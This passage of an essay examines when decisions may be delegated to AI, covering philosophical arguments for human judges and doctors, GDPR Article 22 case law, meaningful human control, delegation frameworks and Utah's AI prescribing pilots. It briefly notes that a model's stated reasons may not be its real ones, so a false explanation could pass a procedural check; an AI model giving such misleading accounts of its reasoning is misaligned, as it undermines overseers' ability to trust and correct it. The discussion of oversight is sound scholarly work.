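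The radiologist's patient is again the hard case, because if even a very good human specialist could have misread the scan, the system met the standard and her family gets nothing. Only a scheme that does not require fault or a defect would reliably compensate them. New Zealand already runs one for injuries caused by medical treatment. A similar scheme for AI could charge developers and hospitals according to how much harm their systems cause, which would give them a reason to prevent errors even when nobody could prove they were at fault.

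## What is owed to the person the decision is about

A no-fault scheme would compensate the family of the radiologist's patient for a machine's mistake, but it would offer nothing to someone whose case the machine got right. Some philosophers think that person can still have a complaint, because no human decided what would happen to her. Their critics reply that people make more mistakes than machines at some tasks, and that the extra mistakes harm patients and defendants.

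### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions should stay with people even if a machine would reach the same answers as human experts. She is thinking of life-altering decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as judges and doctors. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge or doctor has duties to a particular defendant or patient because of her role.
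2. She owes him recognition respect, a term Susienka takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means the respect that people are due simply as human moral agents.
3. If the decision may alter his life, respect requires someone to bear its moral weight. That person must endorse the decision as right for him, knowing what it will mean for his life, and communicate it.
4. A machine cannot do this, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.
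5. A person who only passes on a machine's answer does not do it either.

So even a correct decision can wrong the person it is about if a machine made it. In the abstract of *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka says that in some cases such a decision would be an injustice.

One of Susienka's examples is a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. Suppose a doctor at one insurer spends an hour on a man's file, refuses his claim and rings him to explain. Another insurer's software refuses an identical claim in a second and sends a letter. Both refusals are correct under the policy, yet many people would think the second insurer treated its customer worse. Susienka's view can explain this, because nobody at the second insurer had to face what the refusal would do to the customer.

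But people often fail to take these decisions seriously too. The Cigna doctors who rejected claims without reading them gave patients no more recognition than software would have. The argument therefore supports a right to somebody's serious attention, which is more demanding than a right to a human decision.

Susienka also says that a person deserves a judgement about his own case, not a report about people like him, because probabilities give no information about any individual case. This argument is much less convincing. A doctor's experience is also knowledge of other patients, and a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia helps the doctor decide what to do for this one. The patient can fairly demand that someone look for facts that set him apart, such as an allergy.

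Her argument still leaves room for machines. She objects to reporting a machine's conclusion "without taking it up and endorsing it as our own", so a machine could find the answer if a doctor then considered it and took responsibility for applying it to the patient. Susienka doubts that merely having the power to override the machine would achieve this. She expects people to come under pressure to conform, and thinks the arrangement would distance them from those affected.

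She also worries about the people who hand decisions over. A judge imposing a harsh sentence on someone standing in front of her may start to question the law. Software that accurately applied the US Fugitive Slave Act would have returned people to slavery without any judge having to face them. Many judges who opposed slavery enforced the Act anyway, so facing the person doesn't ensure that a judge will refuse, but it does give her the chance.

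### Diagnosis and sentencing

Susienka groups doctors with judges, whereas Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, contrasts diagnosing cancer with sentencing. He thinks accuracy may be all-important in diagnosis, and it may hardly matter whether a person or a machine provides it. But he thinks replacing a human judge with a robot would sacrifice a valuable reciprocity among fellow citizens, which he considers central to the rule of law, even if the robot's sentences were less biased and more consistent.

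Reciprocity can be understood to mean that a judge lives under the law she applies. She could one day be tried under it, and the defendant could one day sit on a jury. The defendant is also entitled to reasons he can understand, and Tasioulas questions whether a machine-learning system could give reasons of the right kind. Language models now produce explanations that any defendant could follow, but these may not describe what caused the decision.

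Tasioulas also argues that many decisions have several acceptable answers. A white paper he co-wrote for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI (2024) gives the example of sentencing, where judges can reasonably balance retribution, mercy and deterrence in different ways. Choosing among acceptable answers is part of how people and communities define themselves, which is a reason to leave the choice to them. But if two years and four years are both acceptable sentences, the defendant may not want the difference to depend on which judge hears his case. Tasioulas accepts that this conflict is hard and does not claim that one solution is best overall.

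By his test, a doctor could let a machine determine whether a scan shows cancer, but could not let it decide whether a frail woman of ninety should have chemotherapy. Parsons and Rodman make much the same distinction.

Which decisions people should keep also became a public question in late 2026. In October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. In November, Axios reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Newsweek reported that he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes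 a task, such as driving a car. This distinction will not settle many professional cases, because a judge who passes sentence, for example, both completes a task and governs someone.

### What it costs to insist on a person

Insisting on human decisions can do harm. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recalls that in 2018 community pressure led the city of Flint, Michigan, to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human decisions, which had a far lower success rate.

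Suppose that doctors make the wrong decision in 100 of every 1,000 cases of some illness, and a machine does so in 60. If their mistakes are independent of each other, the cases divide like this:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 846 | 54 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 94 | 6 |

If the machine decides instead of the doctors, 94 patients get a correct decision they would not otherwise have had, and 54 lose one. Leaving the decisions to the doctors therefore means that 40 more patients get a wrong one. Nobody knows beforehand which patients will be affected, but each patient's risk of a wrong decision is 10 per cent with a doctor and 6 per cent with the machine.

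This puts a price on respect. Let L be the harm a wrong decision does to a patient, and R the value to him of having a person decide. A human decision is better for him only if:

R > (0.10 − 0.06) × L = 0.04 × L

If a wrong decision means 25 extra days in hospital, a patient who wants a human to decide must value that more than avoiding one of those days, and many people might. If a wrong decision means death, he must value it enough to accept an additional 4 per cent chance of dying, and few people would.

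Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in such fields. The formula clarifies her point, because the downside of a human decision grows with the harm a mistake can do. But R, the value of respect, may rise too, since respect plausibly matters more to someone facing prison than to someone facing a parking fine. Lawmakers would be right to require a human in high-stakes cases only if R rose faster than the harm from mistakes, which seems unlikely when mistakes kill people.

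Defenders of human decisions may reply that better outcomes cannot justify failing to respect a person. Tasioulas objects to theories that would justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching. But those theories allow some people to be sacrificed for the benefit of others. Here every patient faces the same two risks, and the lower one is better for each of them before anyone knows who will die. It would be odd to impose a greater risk of death on all of them out of respect for them.

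A better reply is that the calculation assumes there is a correct answer. A biopsy can show whether a doctor was right about a tumour, but nothing comparable can show that a judge got 100 of 1,000 sentences wrong. Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that the case for replacing flawed human judgement overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest in diagnosis, where Tasioulas is already willing to let machines decide, and weakest in sentencing.

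Patients can also have both benefits if the doctor adopts the machine's answer, tells the patient herself, and departs from it only when she has information the machine lacks, such as the contents of an unread letter. Most of the 40 would then get their correct decisions. The main drawback is that this takes up her time, which a clinic may be tempted to save.

### Can the patient waive it?

If the doctor owes this respect to her patient, the patient should normally be able to release her from the duty, just as he could release a friend from a promise. He can choose the machine for its lower risk of error, or accept the higher risk to have his doctor decide. Competent adults may refuse treatment altogether, so it would be strange to forbid them this smaller risk. A parent's decision to accept the higher risk for a sick child would be much harder to justify.

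Susienka similarly concedes that she does not want to stop people from having an AI judge if they prefer one, for instance because they have suffered biased treatment in a country that applies its laws unequally. She thinks their preference should also prompt reflection on why they trust other people so little.

A patient's waiver means little if he has no real alternative. If he can be seen by the machine today but must wait three months for the doctor, his choice reflects the waiting list more than his values. He also needs to know how often the machine and the doctor are each wrong. And he can waive only what others owe to him. A defendant who is happy with a robot judge cannot speak for his victim, or for citizens who want humans to remain responsible for punishment.

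### When every choice leaves a debt

Susienka thinks professionals owe it to others to bear the weight of a decision. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) treats that weight as a burden that people should sometimes hand to a machine.

Danaher is concerned with tragic choices, in which values or obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Suppose an 80-year-old man and a 50-year-old woman both need a hospital's last ventilator. Danaher thinks that even if giving it to the woman is the better choice, the doctor has still failed the man. He thinks two answers to the case don't remove this problem. A common one is to give the ventilator to whoever is likely to gain more years of healthy life. Another is that the doctor cannot save both, so she has no duty to save both and there is no real conflict.

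To explain this, he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire. If you believe you got married on a Friday and the calendar shows it was a Saturday, you give up that belief entirely. But if you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may still wish you had seen New York. Moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, because an obligation can persist after someone has justifiably failed to meet it.

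Danaher, following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, thinks such conflicts are common because people have many values that no single scale can measure, and because one person cannot replace another. Both claims are controversial. But he thinks it may be enough that they seem true, or that people cannot be sure they are false, because the doctor will still wonder whether she chose rightly. He describes three ways of coping:

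| Strategy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion: people persuade themselves that the choice was easy | They avoid distress and can get on with making decisions | They have to ignore the truth, and the illusion may collapse |
| Delegation: they pass the choice to someone else | Someone better able to bear the burden takes it on | That person may suffer, and the delegators' own moral skills may weaken |
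| Taking the burden: they make the choice and live with it | They face the truth and develop as moral agents | They may suffer guilt and blame that they do not deserve |

Delegating a hard choice to a machine is less of a burden than delegating it to another person because, as far as anyone can tell, machines do not suffer from having to choose. People get this benefit only if they accept a responsibility gap, since a hospital that looks for someone to blame afterwards puts the burden back on its staff. Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and to reliable systems that take the competing values into account. He also wants people to keep making enough hard choices to stay good at making them.

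In the ventilator case, the hospital's system would choose the woman, and the doctor would connect her to the ventilator. The doctor would still see the man die, but would not have to think she had chosen between them. For doctors who face such choices every night for weeks, as some did early in the COVID-19 pandemic, that could be a great relief.

### Danaher's replies to his critics

Danaher considers the objection that a lottery would spare the doctor just as well. He agrees that drawing lots is often right when the claims are equal, and adds that machines can run large lotteries efficiently. But when the claims differ, or when a health service must divide money among many hospitals, people want someone or something to weigh the claims.

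Di Nucci holds that whoever delegates a choice remains responsible for the result. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is not. Two farmers who cannot agree on how to divide a field may sensibly go to an arbitrator, and they are not to blame for where the arbitrator draws the line. Danaher also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

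These replies support a weaker conclusion than he needs. An arbitrator can explain his decision and answer for it, so his involvement does not create a responsibility gap. And if nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, the doctor is blameless whether she makes it herself or delegates it to a machine, though delegating it may make that easier for her and others to believe.

A further objection is that institutions will use machines to hide their part in a decision. Danaher gives the example of Facebook, which critics accused of hiding behind the complexity of its algorithms after its system enabled antisemitic advertising. He accepts that bad actors will call their choices tragic to escape responsibility. He therefore wants open discussion beforehand of whether a choice really is tragic, and insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

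The last objection is that machines make tragic choices more painful, because programmers have to state the trade-offs exactly. A doctor can tell herself that she considered everything, but a programmer writing a formula might have to specify how much an 80-year-old's remaining years count. Danaher concedes part of this, but replies that designers can also build systems that hide how they balance the values, and that hiding the balance is sometimes better.

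Here, relieving the person who decides leaves the person the decision is about worse off. If the man's daughter asks why he did not get the ventilator, a hospital that chose an opaque system to spare its staff cannot tell her. The hospital would do better to have a committee debate and publish a rule beforehand, and let software apply it. The doctor at the bedside would get most of the relief Danaher wants for her, and the committee could answer to the daughter for the rule.

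The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, says it will make her arguments more nuanced but that she will probably keep arguing for closing responsibility gaps. She extends Danaher's example of content moderators, whose work exposes them to traumatising material, to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage. These examples support automation more strongly than the ventilator example does, but for a different reason. Much of the harm to moderators comes from what they watch, so a machine that did the job equally well would help them even if none of their choices were tragic.

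### A sceptic about the right to a human decision

According to *The right to human decision*, governments including those of Canada, China, the United States and Uruguay have endorsed something like the right that Susienka and Tasioulas defend, as have the European Union and the African Union. They typically promise that a person with final authority will review important algorithmic decisions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes a weaker American version, which would let people opt out of automated systems only "where appropriate".

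Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, but Huq's article argues against it. Huq, a law professor who concentrates on decisions by the state, first argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people design every system and choose the data it learns from. He concludes that the right makes sense only as a demand that someone exercise judgement after the machine has classified a particular individual.

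Huq doubts that this would protect anyone's dignity. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may air a person's failings in public, judge her in minutes and dislike her. A machine would spare her that. He suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker is little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share. Expectations do change, but Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, point out that medicine still typically involves a vulnerable person facing an expert. The wish for that expert to care may last longer than Huq expects.

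His hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to ask for a person to look at their case.

Huq replies that a right has to be judged by all its results. People with money or education will probably appeal more often than those with the best cases. Officials cannot easily tell honest appeals from dishonest ones, and they may overturn correct decisions. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding a statistical tool. He thinks the state should improve the system for everyone, and that what people can claim is usually a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

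His evidence is a strong reason not to let officials substitute their hunches for a prediction. It is much less relevant to correcting a record, which is what Taylor needed, because an official with the right documents can determine whether a file is accurate without having to predict better than the machine.

Calibration, at least in the usual statistical sense, would not protect individuals either. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk turn out to have the problem. If one patient in ten is allergic to a drug, a system that gave every patient a 10 per cent risk would be perfectly calibrated without ever identifying anyone with the allergy. Huq presumably has a more useful system in mind, but even an excellent one will sometimes be wrong about someone who could prove the mistake. An institution that refuses to look at her proof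 fails to answer to her, however accurate its system is on average.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

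An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. For health data, only explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest is enough. A European clinic whose system sent out prescriptions by itself would therefore normally need each patient's explicit consent, so the protection in Article 22 is largely one the patient can waive.

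The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. In a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024), the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, noted that a person can satisfy a rule requiring human decisions by signing off a machine-prepared schedule of many decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a similar loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it described its method in general terms but withheld the details, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

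The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender could say it did not know how the score worked, the agency could say it had not decided anything, and people could be left without recourse to either. The ruling made the agency answerable for its credit scores but did not ban them, because an exception might still apply.

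The same reasoning could apply to a patient whose doctor approves whatever a supplier's system recommends. If the doctor relies on the system heavily enough, a court might treat its recommendation as the decision, even if the doctor signed it. However, the ruling concerned a credit agency and a lender, so it is uncertain whether it applies to medicine.

In February 2025 the court strengthened people's right to an explanation. In an Austrian case about a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of her credit rating, it held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Trade secrets do not automatically defeat such a request, but a court or regulator may have to weigh them against the person's right to an explanation.

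Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain relaxed its version in a 2025 Act, which lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards such as human intervention on request. The Act keeps tighter limits for health data. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

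## Conditions under which delegation keeps responsibility intact

Legal safeguards on automated decisions preserve responsibility only if someone can still control the system and answer for what it does. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have proposed conditions for this, and two prescribing pilot programs in Utah provide real cases to apply them to.

### Tracking and tracing

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise sense. They took Fischer and Ravizza's idea of control as responsiveness to reasons and extended it to whole systems of people and machines. Such a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

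1. **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a fact would lead a conscientious doctor to choose another drug, it should change the system's choice too.
2. **Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design or use the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. She also understands that other people may fairly hold her responsible for those effects.

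Neither condition requires anyone to approve each decision, so a system that runs all night without supervision may still be under meaningful control. Approval also does not guarantee control, since a doctor who clicks through a hundred orders may have no meaningful control over them.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the clinic's medical director knows that the prescribing system can't read scanned letters and that patients will rightly blame her if it misses an allergy, but she switches it on anyway to save money. The system meets the tracing condition because she understands both the system and her own position. It fails the tracking condition because it would prescribe penicillin whatever the letter said. She is plainly culpable, so there is no responsibility gap, but the patient still ends up in intensive care.

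Suppose a better system reads every letter and changes its choice whenever a good doctor would. The engineers who understand it assume that doctors check each order, so they don't consider themselves responsible for patients. The doctors know that patients will hold them responsible, but they don't know where the system tends to fail. The system tracks the right reasons, yet nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Patients will do well until the first serious error, after which each group will be able to plausibly blame the other.

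Tracing gets harder when several machines contribute to a decision. In *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020) point out that AI systems often form networks, passing information and decisions to one another and to people. They consider it essential to keep a detailed record of the inputs and outputs at every point.

### The difficulty of measuring control

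A common objection is that nobody can measure either condition. Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that have not arisen, and a test can only sample those situations. A clinic could take 100 old records and add a penicillin allergy to each, first in the allergy field, then in the doctor's notes and finally in a scanned letter. If the system changed the drug for all 100 records in the first test, 92 in the second and none in the third, the clinic would know where tracking fails for allergies, but not whether the system responds correctly to pregnancy, kidney disease or a patient who can't swallow capsules. Tests also can't settle moral disagreements about which reasons are relevant, such as how far a prescribing system should respond to the danger of antibiotic resistance.

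Tracing requires a judgement about what a person understands. A doctor may pass a quiz on the system's limits in January and forget them by June, and the definition doesn't specify how much she has to understand.

In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the two conditions into four properties that engineers could design for. One is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system. This is easier to check than the original conditions, at least in extreme cases, since a system that gives a doctor ten seconds for each order clearly fails. The objection therefore makes meaningful human control a poor standard for regulators to approve systems by, but the objection matters much less when the standard is used to find faults.

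### How delegation can increase control, or lose it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assume that a person can hand over a task and still control it. Ezio Di Nucci defends that assumption in *The Control Paradox* (2021). The paradox is that people introduce a technology to control a task better and then fear that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci argues that delegating control is different from losing it. A woman with diabetes who lets a pump adjust her insulin overnight gives up direct control over each dose but controls her blood sugar better than she could by waking up to inject herself.

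She benefits from no longer adjusting the doses directly, but this also creates the danger, because she now depends on the pump to serve her purpose. Di Nucci sees a similar problem in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to be better governed, and many come to feel they have lost that power.

His view helps explain how a clinic could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up, even if the agent it uses works well throughout. A doctor who doesn't realize they have delegated the choice of drug won't watch how the agent makes it. After a few years, the clinic may have nobody left who can tell a good choice from a bad one. Even if someone spots a problem, the clinic may have cut too many staff to switch the agent off.

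Good results are therefore not enough for control. A passenger on a well-run railway gets where she wants to go, but she doesn't control the train. The woman with the pump has control because she can see her blood sugar, knows what it should be and can go back to injections.

### Three recent frameworks

Three recent proposals offer more detailed rules. Schmitz and Bryson wrote theirs for public offices. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) considers when AI systems should help to regulate AI. Tomašev and colleagues focus mainly on networks in which AI agents pass tasks to one another and to people. The rules in all three also apply to clinics, though none was written chiefly for them.

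Caputo draws on American administrative law, which addresses a problem much like the doctor's. Congress delegates power to agencies that know more than legislators or judges do and may drift from their purpose. Judges control these agencies without becoming experts themselves. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates a major question. Courts then check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, rather than a justification it invented afterwards. Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules, partly because the people a rule affects often know things the agency does not.

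Tomašev and colleagues start from a stricter rule, which they call contract-first decomposition. The delegator keeps dividing a task into smaller pieces until she can verify the outcome of each one, and only then delegates them. Each agent gets only the access its piece requires and, in high-stakes work, keeps that access only as long as necessary. Long chains of agents need "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

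| | Before the handover | During the work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmitz and Bryson | Settle which people will answer for the results. Leave AI out where it would weaken the office's legitimacy or stability | People with real discretion verify that the outputs are correct | Hold those people responsible, and never the system |
| Caputo | Set a limited purpose and a guiding principle. Keep some decisions for people and consult those affected | The system follows a set procedure and gives its reasons | Reviewers check the reasons and the evidence, even if they cannot judge the result |
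| Tomašev and colleagues | Divide the task until each outcome is verifiable. Limit access and agree on monitoring | Monitor progress, demand more human attention where uncertainty is high, and withdraw access if something looks wrong | Verify the result and trace liability back up the chain |

All three put much of the work before the handover, as a senior doctor does when she chooses and instructs a trainee.

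### Where the frameworks conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about whether a person has to be able to check the result. Schmitz and Bryson think it isn't legitimate to credit or blame people for outputs they can't verify within some set range of certainty. Verifying an output doesn't require understanding how the system works. For example, an official can read two documents to check whether software has found the disputed points in them. Caputo thinks a sound procedure can partly make up for not understanding why a system decided as it did.

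Suppose a system predicts which patients with chest infections will develop sepsis. The doctor cannot verify a prediction at the bedside, so on Schmitz and Bryson's view she shouldn't take the blame if it is wrong. Someone who can measure the system's accuracy over thousands of patients is a better candidate for blame. On Caputo's approach, the doctor could at least check that the system had used the latest blood results and that the reasons given for the prediction made sense.

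The weak point of the second approach is its demand for true reasons. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so a false explanation could pass a check on procedure. Caputo hopes that research into models' internals will eventually give people more insight into machines than they have into human agencies. Until then, measuring results protects patients better where they are available.

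Some decisions cannot be verified by any later test, such as whether a frail woman of ninety should have had chemotherapy. A delegator could divide the question into the size of the tumour, the odds of survival and the likely side effects, and verify each answer, but would still have to judge what the answers should mean for this woman. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks need a person to specify the values. Caputo would reach a similar result more directly, by marking some decisions as ones the delegator should keep.

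The frameworks also differ on who can carry liability. In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, an agent can put up money before it starts work and forfeit the money if it fails. That might compensate the man with the penicillin allergy, but it wouldn't give him anyone to question. Schmitz and Bryson would see software that "accepts" liability as an ethics sink unless a person or company were answerable for it. Tomašev and colleagues' scheme also relies heavily on agents delegating further, which the law has traditionally forbidden without permission.

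Schmitz and Bryson's last requirement can rule out a system that meets everyone else's. They think public offices should provide stability as well as carry out legislation, and that some of the slowness people complain about protects them from a rash government. A welfare system that applied every ministerial order within the hour could be dangerous even though it was obedient and verifiable. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents built on the same few models will fail together, but Schmitz and Bryson's worry applies even to a system that never fails. They suggest testing how quickly a government with bad intentions could turn the system against the public.

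### Two pilots in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry.

The earlier of the two pilots lets software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions. Renewals involve more than the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* suggests when it presents them as administrative work that slows clinics down. Under Doctronic's proposal, the software asks whether the drug is still working, whether it has caused side effects, what else the patient takes and whether he has any allergies, which the doctor who approved the amoxicillin should have asked. A doctor who asked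 all these questions would be exercising discretion.

The second pilot, from Nolla Health, covers first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a service that starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved treatments. It treats only adults whose acne is not severe, and it prescribes no oral medication.

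Both pilots do well on limited purpose. Doctronic's software can't start a new treatment, change an old one or renew a controlled drug, and it must work from a fixed list of medicines. People can also take decisions back. A patient can ask for a human physician at any point, a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one, and the state can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason. By Di Nucci's standard, Utah has kept the means of regaining control, but it still needs to notice when to use them.

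Doctronic's pilot did worse on consultation. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement late. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Administrative law treats such consultation as a source of information as well as a courtesy, and the board's doctors were well placed to explain how renewals go wrong. Nolla, by contrast, worked with the board before launching.

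### Who is liable in Utah

The company is the first to answer for harm. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining its system. Its terms of service may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the system's outputs. Doctronic's earlier agreement contains no such ban.

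Patients keep their right to sue, though the agreements word it differently. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves every legal remedy of anyone Doctronic's system harms. Nolla's agreement preserves remedies for physical harm "except as related to the relief granted". The exception probably means that a patient couldn't win just by showing that unlicensed software had prescribed for her, because the state allowed that. She would have to show another fault, such as a defect in the system.

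The doctors' position is less clear. A physician who approves prescriptions in Nolla's first stage is in much the same position as any other prescriber. In Doctronic's pilot, a company physician remains the listed prescriber even after the software starts to decide alone, according to Drug Topics (2026). Utah has agreed not to discipline her for this if she only lends her name and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. That protects her licence but does not rule out a lawsuit. An interviewee told Drug Topics that Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its physicians were both liable. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

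The listed prescriber has formal authority over renewals she may never see. Listing her name can help satisfy the tracing condition only if she understands the system and knows that she may have to answer for it. Sparing her licence is fair if she had no chance to check the renewal, but then her name on it misleads anyone who takes it to mean that a doctor made the decision. Pharmacists, at least, will not be misled, because Doctronic has to tell them which renewals come from the AI.

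Doctronic agreed to hold the two state agencies harmless for claims and losses arising from its work in the pilot, so the agencies, which relaxed the rules, should not have to pay if the experiment goes badly. Under the American Medical Association's principle of placing liability on whoever can best prevent the harm, liability would also fall mainly on the companies, since only they can change the software.

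Utah cannot waive federal law, and how that law applies here remains unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What a run of clean reviews can show

Suppose the physician finds no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the system's true error rate is p, and one case has no bearing on another, the chance of n cases without an error is:

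(1 − p)ⁿ

A system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 cases without an error. One that is wrong 3 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance, the threshold statisticians commonly use. A first stage of 100 cases without an error therefore doesn't rule out an error rate of up to about 3 per cent. Dividing three by the number of cases is an easily remembered way to approximate this upper limit.

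| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors so far | About 3% | About 1.2% |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Highest error rate compatible with no errors in either stage | About 0.6% | About 0.24% |
| Later review | Weekly sample | 5–10% of renewals each month |

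ASCO AI in Oncology describes Nolla's second stage as covering 500 patients. If that means 500 more, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent.

The true error rates may be far below these upper limits. How low they need to be depends on the harm an error can cause. A rate of 0.6 per cent means six wrong prescriptions per thousand patients, which may be tolerable if the usual result is sore skin that heals once the patient stops using the cream. The same rate would be alarming for drugs that can put people in intensive care. Reviewing decisions a day later also makes sense for most acne creams, because the doctor can still ring the patient, but it would have been too late for the man who took amoxicillin.

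The calculation assumes that reviewers miss nothing, which the experiments on automation bias make hard to believe. If they catch only a share d of the errors, the ceiling becomes roughly:

3 / (n × d)

Reviewers who caught only a fifth of the errors, like the least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, could approve all of 100 cases from a system with a 15 per cent error rate, or all of 500 cases from one with a 3 per cent error rate. Dermatology reviewers may be much better at catching errors, but a record of approving every case can't show that they are.

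A review of the first cases can also miss rare kinds of patient. Suppose that for one patient in 500 the decisive fact is in a document the system does not read. The first 100 patients have an 82 per cent chance of including no such patient, and the first 500 have a 37 per cent chance. Even if one appears, a reviewer who looks only at the information the system used will probably approve the prescription. For example, doctors usually advise against some acne creams during pregnancy, but neither a photograph nor a form with no question about pregnancy would show that a patient is pregnant.

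Reviewers also record disagreements, which are not the same as errors. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations. At 96 per cent, the first 100 patients would produce about four disagreements, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as 9 per cent. Some of those disagreements would be the doctor's mistakes. In a study that Doctronic cites, experts reviewed cases where its software and a clinician had reached different diagnoses, and judged the software's performance superior in 36 per cent of them. If Utah treats the doctor's view as the standard, the review can show that the system is about as good as its doctors, but not that it is better. Somebody would have to follow what happened to the patients to find out who was right.

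A clean record also describes the software as it was when the doctors reviewed it. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to update its AI regularly and to use patients' results to train it. That should improve the system, but the version that renews the ten-thousandth prescription may not be the one physicians checked at the start.

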